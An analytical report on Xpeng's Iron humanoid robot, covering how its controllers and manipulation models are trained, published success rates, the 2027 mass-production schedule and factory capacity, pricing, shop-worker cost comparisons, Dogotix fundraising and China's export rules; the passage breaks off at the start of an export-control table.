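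*Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) lists typical rewards. The largest is for walking at the commanded speed:

reward = 2.5 × exp(−e²/0.2)

Here e is the difference between the commanded and actual speed in metres per second. A perfect match earns 2.5 points, an error of 0.2 earns 2.05, and an error of 1 earns almost nothing. Other terms subtract points for errors in body height, leaning the trunk at the wrong angle, and bouncing up and down.

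The researchers tested their controller in simulation on 13 humanoid configurations weighing 18 to 66 kg, and on real versions of seven of them. Walking skill can therefore carry over between quite different bodies, though all of these had two legs.

A robot rewarded only for speed often learns an ugly walk, because it can also stay upright by stamping and shuffling. Engineers therefore record people's movements with motion-capture equipment or ordinary cameras, adjust them to the robot's proportions and reward the simulated robot for following them closely. Xpeng probably uses its human motion data mainly for this.

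The controller then has to work on the real robot, whose friction, weight and motor delays never quite match the simulation. Engineers usually vary these values at random during training, so that the controller learns to work across a range that includes the real ones. Iron's padding and skin probably make this harder, since soft materials resist movement in ways that are difficult to simulate.

To use its hands, Iron also has to estimate the positions of the object and its arm with its own cameras, often while its fingers hide the object. *WinDEX* (2026) describes robot hands that learned by reinforcement learning to copy human hand movements. A simulator supplies the positions of the object and the arm automatically, but the tests on a real hand needed an external camera and software to track them.

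He Xiaopeng told 36Kr that traditional robots use reinforcement learning to control their limbs, which leaves the legs, waist and hands poorly coordinated. He said Xpeng had "rebuilt that logic" but did not say what replaced it. Xpeng may now train one controller for the whole body instead of several for separate parts, possibly still with reinforcement learning.

### Where the training data come from

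Xpeng's Robot Data Factory collects data and trains and tests models in more than 250 scenarios from 15 types of job, according to Monika. Xpeng hasn't defined "scenario", so the count could refer to tasks, such as handing over a brochure, or to different settings for the same task. The count also doesn't measure how many hours or attempts Xpeng recorded.

The most direct way to collect such data is teleoperation. An operator typically wears a headset that shows the robot's camera view and moves the robot's hands with gloves or hand-held controllers. The computer records the images, joint positions, commands and a description of the task. Each recording provides examples of the right movement for a given image and instruction.

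*IronMind* used about 40,000 teleoperated recordings of Iron. If each took a minute, including the time to put the objects back, one operator would have needed about 17 working weeks to make them.

Video of people is much cheaper because it needs no robot. A person can wear a head-mounted camera while cooking or tidying up. *IronMind* trained on more than 10,000 hours of such video and data from other robots before it learned from Iron's own recordings. Homes were the most common setting. The team described every hand movement by its position relative to the camera, because both people and Iron can carry a camera on their heads. It also slowed the human movements to a robot's pace.

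In *XPACE*, Wei, Bai and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 hours of video in four groups: ordinary human video, human video with tracked hands, recordings chosen or staged to resemble Iron's tasks and workplace, and teleoperation of Iron. Their model predicts the next few moments of video as well as the robot's actions, so it can learn even from video without a record of exact hand movements.

*AnyWorld* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turned human video into artificial video of a robot doing the same thing, which can fill specific gaps in training data. A model trained only on robot recordings could put an object in a container, but almost stopped moving if one object was already inside and another was still outside. The researchers concluded that it had learned to treat a container with an object in it as the end of the task. After they added artificial examples of half-finished work, the model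 completed the task.

### How much the extra data helped

All three teams tested their models on a real Iron.

| Experiment | Change tested | Attempts per model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IronMind* | Adding 10,000 hours of earlier training | 60 | 5% | 55% |
| *XPACE*, banana in five positions | Adding human data to robot data | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| *XPACE*, unfamiliar objects nearby | Adding human data to robot data | 20 | 30% | 50% |
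| *XPACE*, three tasks | Adding simulated recoveries from mistakes | 60 | 61.7% | 86.7% |
| *AnyWorld*, grasping a banana | Adding artificial robot video | 20 | 20% | 55% |

The six tasks in *IronMind* involved objects, grips or instructions that were new to the model, such as lifting a kettle by its handle. The model succeeded in 33 of 60 attempts (55%), which is compatible with a true success rate between about 42% and 67%.

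The improvement came surprisingly late. No model trained on 5,000 hours of data or less succeeded more than 11.7% of the time, although the error in predicting movements fell smoothly as the data grew. The last doubling of the data reduced that error by only about 0.02. A task fails if any stage fails, so small gains at each stage may have combined into a large gain in overall success. Or this training run may have turned out well by chance, which repeated runs could check.

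Chance alone could plausibly explain the difference in either of the two *XPACE* comparisons with only 20 attempts per model, though both differences are in the same direction. More strikingly, *XPACE* reports that Iron stacked bowls in 15 of 20 attempts. It had learned the task from human data, as its robot training data contained no bowl stacking.

The simulated recoveries address a common weakness of training by imitation. Skilled operators make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to correct them. Wei and colleagues' model generated video of a hand drifting off course and returning, and the team mixed these examples into further training. The experiment did not separate the effect of the new examples from that of the extra training, so the extra training may explain part of the gain.

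The largest gain was in pouring, from 50% to 95%, but the researchers counted an attempt as successful once Iron had lifted the bottle and tilted it past 45 degrees. It didn't have to hit a glass. In the video that Xpeng released the day before AI Day, Iron poured wine into a glass, which is a harder task than the published test, but the video doesn't include a success rate. According to 王, Xpeng said that large models controlled the pouring, without preset programs or human intervention.

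### Do driving models help a robot?

These experiments show that data from people can help Iron. They provide little evidence about data from cars, because the teams built their training sets from human video and robot recordings, and none of *XPACE*'s four data groups contains driving.

Xpeng's strongest case for sharing across machines is WorldGPT, a model it trained on data from six kinds of machine, including cars, robot arms, drones and boats. 新浪科技's *登顶Waymo智驾榜单，12个SOTA* (2026) explains that a car's actions differ completely from an arm's, but cameras on both record the same three-dimensional world. Judging whether a car fits through a gap is similar to judging whether a box fits on a crowded table.

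WorldGPT takes about one second of video and an instruction, predicts the next few seconds, and plans an action. It is too large to run on a car or robot, so Xpeng uses it as a "teacher" in a data centre. Each machine gets a smaller "student" model that learns to reproduce WorldGPT's outputs, a process called distillation.

WorldGPT came first or joint first on 12 benchmarks, including a Waymo driving test with 4,021 recordings of rare situations. Another was Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, where it succeeded 95.2% of the time. 新浪科技 concludes that training on different machines improved the model's abilities in each field. The scores show that one model can both drive and control an arm well, but not that driving data made it better with the arm, because a model of the same size trained only on robot data might have scored just as highly. Meta-World's arm also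 has a simple gripper, while each of Iron's hands has 21 degrees of freedom.

Vision is the part of Xpeng's car software most likely to carry over to Iron. In July 2026 Xpeng released TuringViT, a network that turns images into compact features for its driving, cockpit and robot models, according to TechNode's *XPENG releases TuringViT for smart driving and humanoid robots* (2026). Both a car and a robot have to recognise people, estimate distances and predict where someone will walk next, though Iron does this indoors and at lower speed when it leads a visitor across a showroom.

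Handling objects differs from driving because it requires contact. A driving model learns to keep the car from touching anything, and the recordings it is trained on contain almost no examples of useful contact. A robot's hand has to touch objects and control how much force it applies, which cameras measure poorly.

Chen, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that even their artificial video of hands at work can't fully capture touch and contact forces. Driving video provides less information about these, since it doesn't show hands handling objects. Xpeng lists the controls for its driving simulator, X-World, as the car's actions, other traffic, lane lines and road edges, and camera settings, none of which would help simulate a finger pressing on a lid.

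Experiments by other researchers give mixed results. In *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (2024), Jonathan Yang and colleagues trained one model to control robot arms, drones, four-legged robots and wheeled bases. Adding navigation data made the arms more reliable when the camera was on the wrist, a view from which reaching for an object looks much like driving towards it. Iron's main cameras are in its head, so it may benefit less.

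Ria Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CrossFormer on 900,000 recordings from 20 types of robot. It performed as well as models built for a single type, but they found no significant benefit from sharing data between types. Using one model for many types of robot can therefore save development work without making any of them more capable.

This may also explain He Xiaopeng's estimate that cars and robots share about 70% of their AI software. Training tools, data processing and image recognition could make up most of the code, even if driving data did nothing to improve how Iron uses its hands.

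A controlled comparison could directly measure the benefit of driving data. *EgoWAM* (2026) trained the same model on either one two-armed robot or four different ones, kept the network and training method fixed, and tested each version from 100 new starting situations. Xpeng could similarly train two versions of Iron's model on the same robot data, add driving data to only one, and test route-finding and object handling separately. Driving data would probably help Iron more in walking to the right car than in picking up the brochure.

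## When will Iron be mass-produced, and how firm is the date?

Xpeng plans to start mass-producing Iron's hardware in January 2027. It will probably meet that date in a narrow sense, because the assembly line already exists and the company hasn't said how many robots it must build for mass production to count as started. How many it will make during 2027 is much less certain.

### The plan for 2027

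IT之家's *小鹏：预计 2027 年 1 月高阶通用人形机器人进入硬件量产阶段* (2026), published the day after Xpeng's twelfth-anniversary party on 5 December, gives the latest timetable. Xpeng expects hardware mass production to begin in January 2027. In the first quarter, Iron will work as a trainee sales assistant in some of Xpeng's Chinese shops. Xpeng aims to launch it in the second quarter and start selling it worldwide in the second half of the year. According to 黄's *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布* (2026), the second-quarter launch is for outside business customers, and homes come later.

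The date for using Iron in Xpeng's own shops is easier to keep than the date for launching it to outside customers. Xpeng alone decides when a robot is good enough to greet visitors in its shops, and its staff can help one that gets stuck. A launch for outside customers also requires a price, a repair service and a robot that people outside the company can operate.

王 reported for Xinhua Finance that He Xiaopeng announced at AI Day that Iron would launch in February. TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) and Xpeng's December timetable both give the second quarter for the launch. February is probably a mistake, since the Chinese terms for "February" and "second quarter" both begin with the word for "two".

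### How the target moved

When He Xiaopeng unveiled the 2025 Iron in November 2025, he said large-scale production would begin by the end of 2026, according to Monika's *XPENG unveils next-generation humanoid robot IRON*. Later that month, Xpeng told investors that its new businesses would move into scaled production and operational testing within 12 months but would add little revenue at first, according to the call summary in StatementDog's *Xpeng Inc (XPEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

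Xpeng gave its most ambitious forecast in July 2026, when it expected to make more than 1,000 robots a month by the end of the year. *Race against Tesla*, a South China Morning Post article, took the figure from a company statement (Ren, 2026). When the production line opened on 8 September, Xpeng still planned to start mass production by the end of 2026, but its release gave no monthly figure (XPENG, 2026).

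Accounts of the earnings call on 16 November conflict on when production will start. Modern Robotics reports that He Xiaopeng moved the start to 1 January. 孙 (2026), in *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用*, reports that Xpeng was still preparing for hardware production at the end of the year, and DoNews's *小鹏集团的下一步* (2026) also gives the end of 2026. These accounts could all describe the same plan, because 1 January is only a day after the old deadline. At AI Day, nine days after the call, the date was given only as "January".

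The start of production has therefore slipped by a month at most, which is minor for a new kind of product. But a company that begins series production in January can hardly have been making 1,000 robots a month in December, and Xpeng hasn't published a new date for reaching that rate. Its July statement mentioned manufacturing capacity, so Xpeng may have meant the number the line could make rather than its planned output. Even then, nobody outside the company has confirmed that the line has that capacity.

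Xpeng has also narrowed the wording of its promise. In November 2025 it promised large-scale production of the robot, but it now promises production of the robot's hardware, which it can deliver even if the software is unfinished.

Xpeng hasn't pushed back its target for customer deliveries. In July and September it promised deliveries in 2027, and in November it added a plan to launch in the second quarter. The second-quarter target will be a better test of Xpeng's planning, because a year-long window is hard to miss.

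### The factory

In its account of AI Day, Gasgoo calls Iron's assembly line "fully automated", but Xpeng says only that more than 80% of the core processes are automated. Xpeng hasn't listed which processes it counts as core. Threading cables through joints and fitting soft skin are hard to automate, so people may still do much of that work.

Xpeng's release describes the factory as ready for rapid expansion but gives no capacity figure. The only one comes from *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, which says without naming a source that the line can finish one robot every 2.5 minutes at full capacity. The article also appears to misunderstand Iron's global rollout, describing it as the arrival of a next-generation humanoid in the second half of 2027. The capacity figure needs confirmation from Xpeng, a supplier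 or a visitor who has timed the line.

If it is right, the line could make 24 robots an hour. With two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year, that comes to:

24 × 16 × 250 = 96,000 robots a year

A production line can finish a robot every 2.5 minutes even if each one takes much longer to build. If the line had 40 stations and every robot spent 2.5 minutes at each, assembly would take 100 minutes, with 40 robots on the line at once. The slowest station limits how often the line can finish a robot.

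Parts would have to arrive just as quickly. If each of Iron's 76 degrees of freedom has its own motor, the factory would use a motor every two seconds. Besides building the line, Xpeng would therefore need dozens of suppliers to keep up with it.

| Target | Robots a year | Time between robots on the same shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a month | 12,000 | 20 minutes |
| Reported full capacity | 96,000 | 2.5 minutes |
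| One million a year | 1,000,000 | About 14 seconds |

The July target would use only an eighth of the reported capacity. The two figures are compatible, since a company may build a line with room to grow, but output in 2027 can't be inferred from the 2.5-minute figure.

The million-robot goal dates from November 2025. Ren describes it as selling one million robots by 2030, which could mean a cumulative total. Yicai Global's *Xpeng’s Third-Quarter Loss Shrinks 79%* and StatementDog's summary both give the figure as a million a year. They are probably right, because both report on the earnings call where Xpeng discussed the goal.

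Xpeng would need similar growth whether the target is a million robots in 2030 alone or a running total of a million by the end of that year. If it makes 12,000 robots in 2027, it would have to multiply its output by about 4.4 every year to meet the first target and by about four to meet the second. Either pace would be extraordinary for a machine this complicated. Xpeng needed eleven years to reach about 430,000 cars a year, and cars already had established uses. According to Modern Robotics, He Xiaopeng said at AI Day that the world market for advanced robots might be only tens of thousands of units today.

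### What "mass production" can mean

Manufacturers usually reach mass production in stages. Engineers first build prototypes, largely by hand, to find out whether the design works. They then make trial batches with the intended parts and tools. Next, the factory does a validation run, building robots on the final line to check that it can repeat the process. The official start of production follows, and then the ramp-up, in which output rises over months while engineers remove faults and bottlenecks.

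The Chinese word for mass production, 量产, can refer to any point from the official start onwards, and no rule sets a minimum number of units. Whether a company finishes ten identical robots on its production line in January or a thousand, it can say that mass production has started.

At AI Day, He Xiaopeng said the first Iron had passed production validation, Gasgoo reports. This step is necessary, but one robot isn't enough to show that the process is repeatable. To show this, Xpeng would need to report how many robots it built in the validation run and how many passed every test without repairs.

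Xpeng also has little need for large numbers early in the year. If it put two robots in each of 100 shops, the first-quarter trial would need 200 robots, which Xpeng could build in a little over eight hours at the reported full production speed. A sensible manufacturer would build slowly until outside customers start buying, because any fault the shop trial reveals will be in every robot already made.

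Xpeng has a good reason to build the hardware before the software is finished. It wants to use its shops to improve Iron's algorithms, and 黄 reports that He Xiaopeng expects data from large numbers of working robots to speed up the development of its AI models. Updates over the internet can add abilities to robots already in use, but they can't fix a badly placed camera or a weak finger, so Xpeng is betting that the shop trial will reveal mostly software problems.

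### What usually holds up a humanoid

Hands are a common bottleneck and can hold up delivery even when nearly everything else on a robot is assembled. In October 2025, The Information reported that Tesla had a stock of Optimus bodies without hands and forearms, which its engineers were still struggling to get right.

Gearboxes could also limit production. Many humanoids use strain-wave gears, in which a thin steel cup flexes as it turns and engages with a rigid outer ring. These gears are compact and have almost no play, but their teeth need very precise machining and the cup can wear out or crack. Their makers built their businesses supplying industrial robot arms, which typically have six joints. Excluding its hands, Iron has 34 degrees of freedom, so 1,000 Irons could need as many gearboxes as about 5,700 industrial arms. Xpeng hasn't said which type of gear it uses in each joint.

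Xpeng has at least chosen suppliers. 孙 reports that it has signed nomination agreements, which in the car industry settle which company will make a part. The agreements don't guarantee that the supplier can make enough good parts by January.

Small defect rates add up quickly in a machine with so many parts. Suppose each of Iron's 76 joints has a 99% chance of passing its first test, independently of the others. The chance that a whole robot passes is:

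0.99⁷⁶ ≈ 0.47

More than half the robots would need a repair before leaving the factory. If each joint passed 99.9% of the time, about 93% of the robots would need no repair. The 1,500 tactile sensing points make a fault-free robot even harder to build, unless Xpeng accepts a few dead points, as screen makers sometimes accept dead pixels.

Testing also takes space and time. If every robot had to walk, grip and balance for four hours before shipment, a line finishing 24 robots an hour would need 96 test bays running constantly. A line finishing 1,000 a month would need only 12. Four hours is an assumption, but a long test is hard to avoid because many faults in gears and wiring appear only after the parts have warmed up and moved for a while.

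Other faults appear only in use. If Xpeng had 1,000 robots working eight hours a day, and each broke down once every 1,000 hours on average, about eight would fail every day. Xpeng would need technicians and spare parts in every city where it had customers, and might hold back deliveries until the failure rate fell. The million-cycle test of the hand is useful preparation, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the whole robot.

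Money is unlikely to delay the first robots, since Xpeng had RMB 45.41 billion in cash reserves at the end of September, according to 黄. On the November earnings call, He Xiaopeng said the biggest challenge of the next two years was to make an advanced robot that is high in quality, safe and able to work in varied business settings, 孙 reports. That period extends past the planned start of production, which suggests that he expects the early robots to do a limited range of work.

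### What other companies have built

Comparisons between humanoid makers are easy to get wrong because some companies announce production, while others announce shipments, orders or capacity. A robot counted as produced may still be in the warehouse. A shipment may go to the company's own factory, and an order may cover robots that the company won't build for a year. Capacity is only what a factory could make if it had the parts and customers.

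The figures below are mostly for 2025. The shipment estimates are from the research firm Omdia, unless the table says otherwise.

| Company | Built or shipped | Orders, capacity and targets |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | 5,168 shipped in 2025; 10,000th robot built by March 2026, according to the company | Not compared here |
| Unitree (China) | 4,200 shipped in 2025; more than 5,500 according to the company | Its founder's forecast of 10,000 to 20,000 shipments in 2026 |
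| UBTech (China) | About 1,000 shipped in 2025 | Orders worth more than RMB 1.3 billion in 2025; planned capacity of 5,000 a year in 2026 |
| Tesla (US) | About 150 in 2025 | Target of about 5,000 in 2025 |
| Figure (US) | About 150 in 2025 | Factory designed for up to 12,000 a year |

Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025. Xpeng's July target of 1,000 a month would come to 12,000 a year, nearly as many, and its factory's reported capacity is more than seven times the 2025 total. The market has grown since then, but these are still very large numbers for a newcomer.

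Tesla's trouble building humanoid robots is the most useful warning, because Tesla, like Xpeng, makes cars and designs its own chips. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told staff in March 2025 that Tesla aimed to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. In January 2026 he admitted that the robots weren't yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories. By July, Ren reports, Tesla hadn't sold one, although it planned to convert a car plant in Fremont, California, to make them.

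In March 2025, Figure announced a factory that could build up to 12,000 robots a year, but Omdia estimates that it shipped about 150 that year. A new factory rarely runs at full speed in its first year, so the gap isn't necessarily a failure, but it is a reason not to read Iron's 2.5-minute capacity figure as a production forecast.

The Chinese companies have built far more robots, but often simpler ones. Many of Unitree's humanoids are small and don't have five-fingered hands. AgiBot's totals include robots with a humanlike upper body on wheels, which made up 1,412 of the 5,000 robots it had built by December 2025. UBTech's Walker S2, a full-size factory robot, is closer to Iron in size, but UBTech's output was much lower.

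UBTech also illustrates the gap between orders and shipments. Customers signed contracts worth RMB 1.3 billion, but it's impossible to calculate how many robots they ordered without knowing the prices and what else the contracts include. Some of the robots were also for delivery in later years.

AgiBot's record gives a rough idea of what Xpeng might manage if all goes well. AgiBot finished its 1,000th robot in January 2025 and its 5,000th eleven months later, averaging about 360 a month. It then made the next 5,000 in under four months, at more than 1,300 a month. So 1,000 a month is possible, but AgiBot took more than a year after its first thousand robots to reach that rate. If Xpeng improved at the same pace, it would build a few thousand Irons in 2027 and reach its July target some time in 2028. It could go faster because it has an automated line and experience making cars, or slower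 because each Iron has two 21-jointed hands and a full covering of skin.

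## Who will buy Iron, and can it pay for itself?

Xpeng expects to sell nearly all its Irons to other businesses, for more than RMB 300,000 (about US$45,000) each. At that price, the robot can compete with a shop worker's wages only if it needs little help and few repairs. Xpeng would have to sell about 20,000 Irons to cover its robot research spending for 2026 alone.

### The price and the margin

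He Xiaopeng compared Iron's price to that of the GX, Xpeng's high-end SUV, in an interview that Bloomberg published on 1 December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *何小鹏：未来3到5年小鹏人形机器人赚的钱将超过汽车主业* (2026). He expected a profit margin of around 50%, nearly four times the margin on cars, and forecast that robots would earn Xpeng more than cars within three to five years.

Brian Gu had hinted at a lower price on 26 November, when he told Bloomberg TV that Iron could cost close to the median selling price of an electric car, Modern Robotics reports. Xpeng's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026, including services, was about RMB 205,000 per car delivered, so its average car sells for less than that. Iron's minimum price is therefore at least 46% above Xpeng's average car price. Xpeng has promised exact prices only for the launch in 2027.

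The 50% margin is probably a gross margin, which leaves out the costs of research, marketing and administration, so a business can have a margin that high and still lose money. Xpeng's gross margin on cars was 13.1% in the third quarter.

To earn a 50% margin at a price of RMB 300,000, Xpeng has to build and deliver each robot for RMB 150,000. If joint modules make up half of that, as in the industry data that 杨杰 cited, Xpeng has about RMB 75,000 for the 34 joints outside the hands, or about RMB 2,200 per joint. The two hands together could cost at most about RMB 37,500.

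He Xiaopeng has said that software makes up about 10% of a car's cost but could reach 50% of a robot's, according to a second 凤凰网 article. Companies usually record most software development as research spending, which gross margin excludes. If Xpeng does the same, its gross margin on robots will leave out much of their cost.

In August, He Xiaopeng argued that good humanoids would be scarce, which would push their price and gross profit well above a car's, Sina Finance reported. But he also told KrASIA that people relate to humanoids emotionally, which raises sales and so lowers costs. These arguments apply to different periods. Scarcity can support a high price in the first year or two, but by the time Xpeng builds robots in large numbers, its competitors may be doing so too.

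### The customers

Xpeng currently plans for about 98% of the robots to go to outside business partners. 凤凰网科技 contrasts these partners with Xpeng's own operations, while Modern Robotics contrasts them with consumers. Either way, very few robots would be left for households.

Iron will go to Xpeng's own shops first, Gu said in October in CNA's *China's Xpeng targets overseas robotaxi trials next year* (2026). 孙 reports that outside sales will follow in the second half of 2027 and that Gu thinks Xpeng could eventually deliver more robots than cars.

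The 98% is a share of planned production, and the accounts of the interview include no robot numbers or buyers' names. Baosteel, the steelmaker that agreed in 2025 to try Iron for inspection, is still the best-known outside partner, but Xpeng no longer plans to start with industrial work.

Iron's first jobs will be guiding shoppers and museum visitors. He Xiaopeng chose them because the demand is clear and the setting is controlled, according to Modern Robotics. A museum guide follows a known route, talks about a fixed collection and rarely has to pick anything up. Mistakes also do less harm than in a factory, where a badly fitted part can stop an assembly line. A visitor who gets a muddled answer can ask again.

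Xpeng plans to add training, livestreaming and hosting later, Gasgoo reports. All three depend mainly on speech and gestures. He Xiaopeng said he didn't want Iron to be "just a giant toy" that ends up in a warehouse after the show. That is a risk with this kind of work, because a talking screen or a phone app can also explain an exhibit at a small fraction of the price. To justify its higher price, Iron has to attract people, lead them around and keep their attention.

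### The year of tightening screws

Xpeng first tried Iron in its own car factory, where the robot spent a year tightening screws with a power driver on the assembly line. The company considered this the easiest human task to replace. The fullest account is second-hand: *Xpeng AI Day XXXX*, a post on the Motley Fool investors' forum, summarises He Xiaopeng's talk at the November 2025 AI Day.

According to the post, Xpeng concluded that the work wouldn't be efficient on a large scale. Iron did the job worse than employees did, and repairs and replacements made it expensive. The post doesn't say how many screws the robot tightened per hour, how often it failed or which parts broke, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short.

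The result is credible because it went against the interests of Xpeng, which had presented the 2024 Iron as a factory worker a year earlier. It also makes sense mechanically, because tightening screws puts the same load on the same fingers and wrist thousands of times a day. A factory can instead automate the task with a fixed screwdriving machine, which has no legs, face or fingers to maintain.

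The trial used an earlier robot, so it doesn't show that the production Iron would fail at the same job. The new hand has passed a test of one million cycles. He Xiaopeng still expects humanoids to work widely in factories, but later than his competitors predict.

### Subscriptions, skills and models

He Xiaopeng said at the 2026 AI Day that one-off hardware sales wouldn't support lasting growth, so customers will also pay for software and token subscriptions.

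A software subscription is a regular fee for the robot's abilities and updates. A token subscription presumably charges by how much the AI model processes, as many AI companies do. Iron does most of its computing on its own chips, where extra tokens cost Xpeng almost nothing, so a token fee would make most sense for requests that the robot sends to a larger model in a data centre.

A flat fee is easy for a shop to budget for, while a token fee rises with the number of customers who talk to the robot. A shop whose Iron draws a crowd every Saturday could face a larger bill without selling more goods. Buyers will also want to know which abilities Iron keeps if they stop paying.

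The Skills Store and the Model Store are meant to let other companies sell abilities for Iron. Xpeng will provide development tools and packages of skills that these companies can adapt. A museum specialist, for example, could build a package for leading school groups and sell it to many museums.

Such a store needs many robots in use before it attracts developers. If Xpeng had 20,000 Irons in use and 5% of their owners bought a skill for RMB 1,000, the developer would take in RMB 1 million before Xpeng's share. With 1,000 robots, the developer would take in RMB 50,000, which wouldn't cover one engineer's salary for long. Xpeng will probably have to write most of the early skills itself.

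Xpeng also hopes to earn money from robots it doesn't build. Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026) suggests that WorldGPT, Xpeng's model for many kinds of machine, could earn it a share of the revenue when, for example, a German company sells a robot arm. Xpeng's plan to charge car owners a subscription for advanced driver assistance in 2027 is a closer test of whether its customers will pay for software.

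### What a shop would pay

RMB 300,000 spread over three years is about RMB 8,300 a month. China's National Bureau of Statistics put the average wage in urban private companies at RMB 69,476 for 2024, or about RMB 5,800 a month. That average covers all industries, and many shop assistants earn less. If social insurance and other contributions add 30%, an average employee costs about RMB 7,500 a month.

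Iron can work more hours a month than a full-time employee. In a shop that opens for ten hours a day, it can work about 8 hours and 20 minutes a day after charging breaks, or 250 hours in a 30-day month, compared with about 174 for the employee.

The table compares the cost per hour. The subscription (RMB 1,000 a month), repairs (10% of the purchase price a year) and amount of help are assumptions, since Xpeng hasn't published these figures.

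| Worker | Monthly cost | Hours a month | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee on the average private-sector wage | RMB 7,500 | 174 | RMB 43 |
| Iron, purchase price only | RMB 8,300 | 250 | RMB 33 |
| Iron with subscription and repairs | RMB 11,800 | 250 | RMB 47 |
| The same, with ten minutes of staff help per hour | RMB 13,600 | 250 | RMB 55 |

Iron is cheaper than the employee only if it costs almost nothing to run. The comparison also favors Iron because it treats an hour of the robot's work as equal to an hour of a person's. A shop assistant can take payments, restock shelves and deal with complaints, so if Iron only greets and guides people, the shop may still need the same number of staff.

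If Iron lasted five years instead of three, its cost with subscription and repairs would fall from RMB 47 to RMB 34 an hour, and it could be a reasonable purchase even if it needed some help from staff. Longer opening hours would also help. A hotel reception or an airport could use Iron at night, when staff are expensive and visitors are few, although the extra hours would wear out its battery and joints sooner.

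According to Modern Robotics, He Xiaopeng said the hard part is building robots that cover their costs without constant human help.

Some businesses will buy Iron to attract customers and may not expect it to replace staff. Xpeng could use it this way in its own showrooms. The company earned a gross profit of at most about RMB 27,000 per car in the third quarter, so a robot that costs RMB 150,000 to build would have to bring in about six extra car sales to pay for itself, or two a year over three years. That is a modest target for a busy showroom. Xpeng could test whether Iron meets it by comparing sales in showrooms with and without the robot, preferably after the novelty has worn off.

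### What rivals charge

Iron will be expensive for a Chinese humanoid, though not the most expensive. UBTech priced its most lifelike robots from RMB 119,800 to RMB 990,000, according to a June 2026 headline in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. UBTech's founder, Zhou Jian, defended the prices by citing the difficulty of the technology and of mass production.

Unitree's humanoids are much cheaper than Iron. The R1 started at RMB 39,900 at its July 2025 launch, and the G1 with five-finger hands cost $21,000 earlier that year, less than half of Iron's minimum price. Both are smaller than Iron and lack its full covering of skin. A buyer who mainly wants a robot to wave and dance at a shop opening may not care about these differences, or may rent a robot for the day.

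### What Xpeng has to sell

Xpeng's robot research spending for 2026 is approaching RMB 3 billion, He Xiaopeng said at the AI Day. The number of robots it must sell to cover that sum depends heavily on the margin:

| Gross margin at RMB 300,000 | Gross profit per robot | Sales needed to cover RMB 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, He Xiaopeng's forecast | RMB 150,000 | 20,000 |
| 30% | RMB 90,000 | About 33,000 |
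| 13.1%, Xpeng's current car margin | RMB 39,300 | About 76,000 |

Even the lowest of these numbers is more than the total of about 13,000 humanoids that all companies shipped in 2025, by Omdia's estimate. It also covers only one year of research and leaves out the cost of salespeople, technicians and the factory. Subscriptions would reduce the number somewhat. At RMB 1,000 a month, a robot would bring in RMB 36,000 over three years, though Xpeng would spend some of that on data centres and support.

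He Xiaopeng nevertheless expects a good profit. He predicted it within a year of mass production, according to 孙, or in the first year after deliveries begin, according to the financial newswire 人民财讯. If Xpeng sold 5,000 robots that year at the full margin, its gross profit on them would be RMB 750 million, a quarter of its 2026 research spending. The prediction is plausible only if he leaves research out of the calculation or expects far higher sales.

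He Xiaopeng's forecast that robots will overtake cars also depends on what he counts as profit. At its third-quarter rate, Xpeng's car business would earn a gross profit of at most RMB 12.7 billion a year. Matching that would take up to 85,000 robots a year at RMB 150,000 each. But Xpeng made a net loss of RMB 870 million that quarter. If car profits stay that low, robots could overtake them with much smaller sales, and the forecast would partly reflect a bad car market. He Xiaopeng told Bloomberg that the next year or two would be very hard for car makers.

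### Outside money and the fear of a bubble

In August 2026, Dogotix, Xpeng's robot subsidiary, agreed to sell about US$900 million of new shares. Yicai Global's *Xpeng's Robotics Unit to Secure Over USD900 Million in First Fundraiser* (2026) calls this a record for robotics and other physical AI in China. The investment firm IDG Capital led the round, and the technology companies Tencent and Alibaba joined as strategic investors.

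A third of the roughly $900 million lined up for Xpeng's robotics unit comes from Xpeng and its executives. 财新网's *小鹏机器人业务拟融资9亿美元 投后估值63亿美元* (2026) puts outside investors' share at about $600 million. HedgeCo.Net's *XPeng's Dogotix Robotics Unit Lined Up About US$900 Million, Warrants Aside* (2026) divides the rest into $200 million from an Xpeng subsidiary and $100 million from executives. The executives also received warrants, which let them buy another $500 million of shares later. HedgeCo.Net warns against counting the warrants as money raised, and noted in August that the deal still depended on approvals and other conditions.

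The $900 million is about RMB 6 billion, enough to fund two years of research at the 2026 rate. The deal values Dogotix at about $6.3 billion (RMB 42 billion), which equals the gross profit on about 280,000 Irons at He Xiaopeng's margin. The company has not yet sold an Iron, and investors are paying for growth well beyond the robot's use as a shop guide.

The Chinese government has warned that too much money is going into humanoids. In November 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, said that China had more than 150 humanoid makers and that very similar products could flood the market. More than half of the companies were start-ups or had come from other industries, as Xpeng had.

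A glut would hurt Xpeng mostly by pushing prices down. If competitors who needed cash sold similar robots for RMB 200,000, Xpeng would have to match that price or persuade buyers that Iron was worth 50% more. At that price, if Iron still cost the same to build, Xpeng's gross profit per robot would fall by two-thirds, to RMB 50,000. Its large cash reserves would let it survive a price war longer than most start-ups could, and some competitors would probably go out of business.

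### China's new export rules

On 30 November 2026, China's commerce ministry and customs administration announced export controls on some legged robots and related goods. From 29 December, companies will need a licence to export them. According to Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson said that the goods could have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that the ministry would approve applications that meet the rules.

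The official text, Announcement No. 63 of 2026, exempts one- and two-legged robots unless they can be joined together into a robot that the rules control. It covers any other complete walking robot that has radio or satellite communication or exceeds any one of several limits. These include a weight of 80 kg with its battery and rated load (65 kg without the battery), a speed of 20 km/h, a range of 15 km and a climbing height of 30 cm.

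| Controlled goods | Main condition | Does it apply to Iron? |
|---|---|---|
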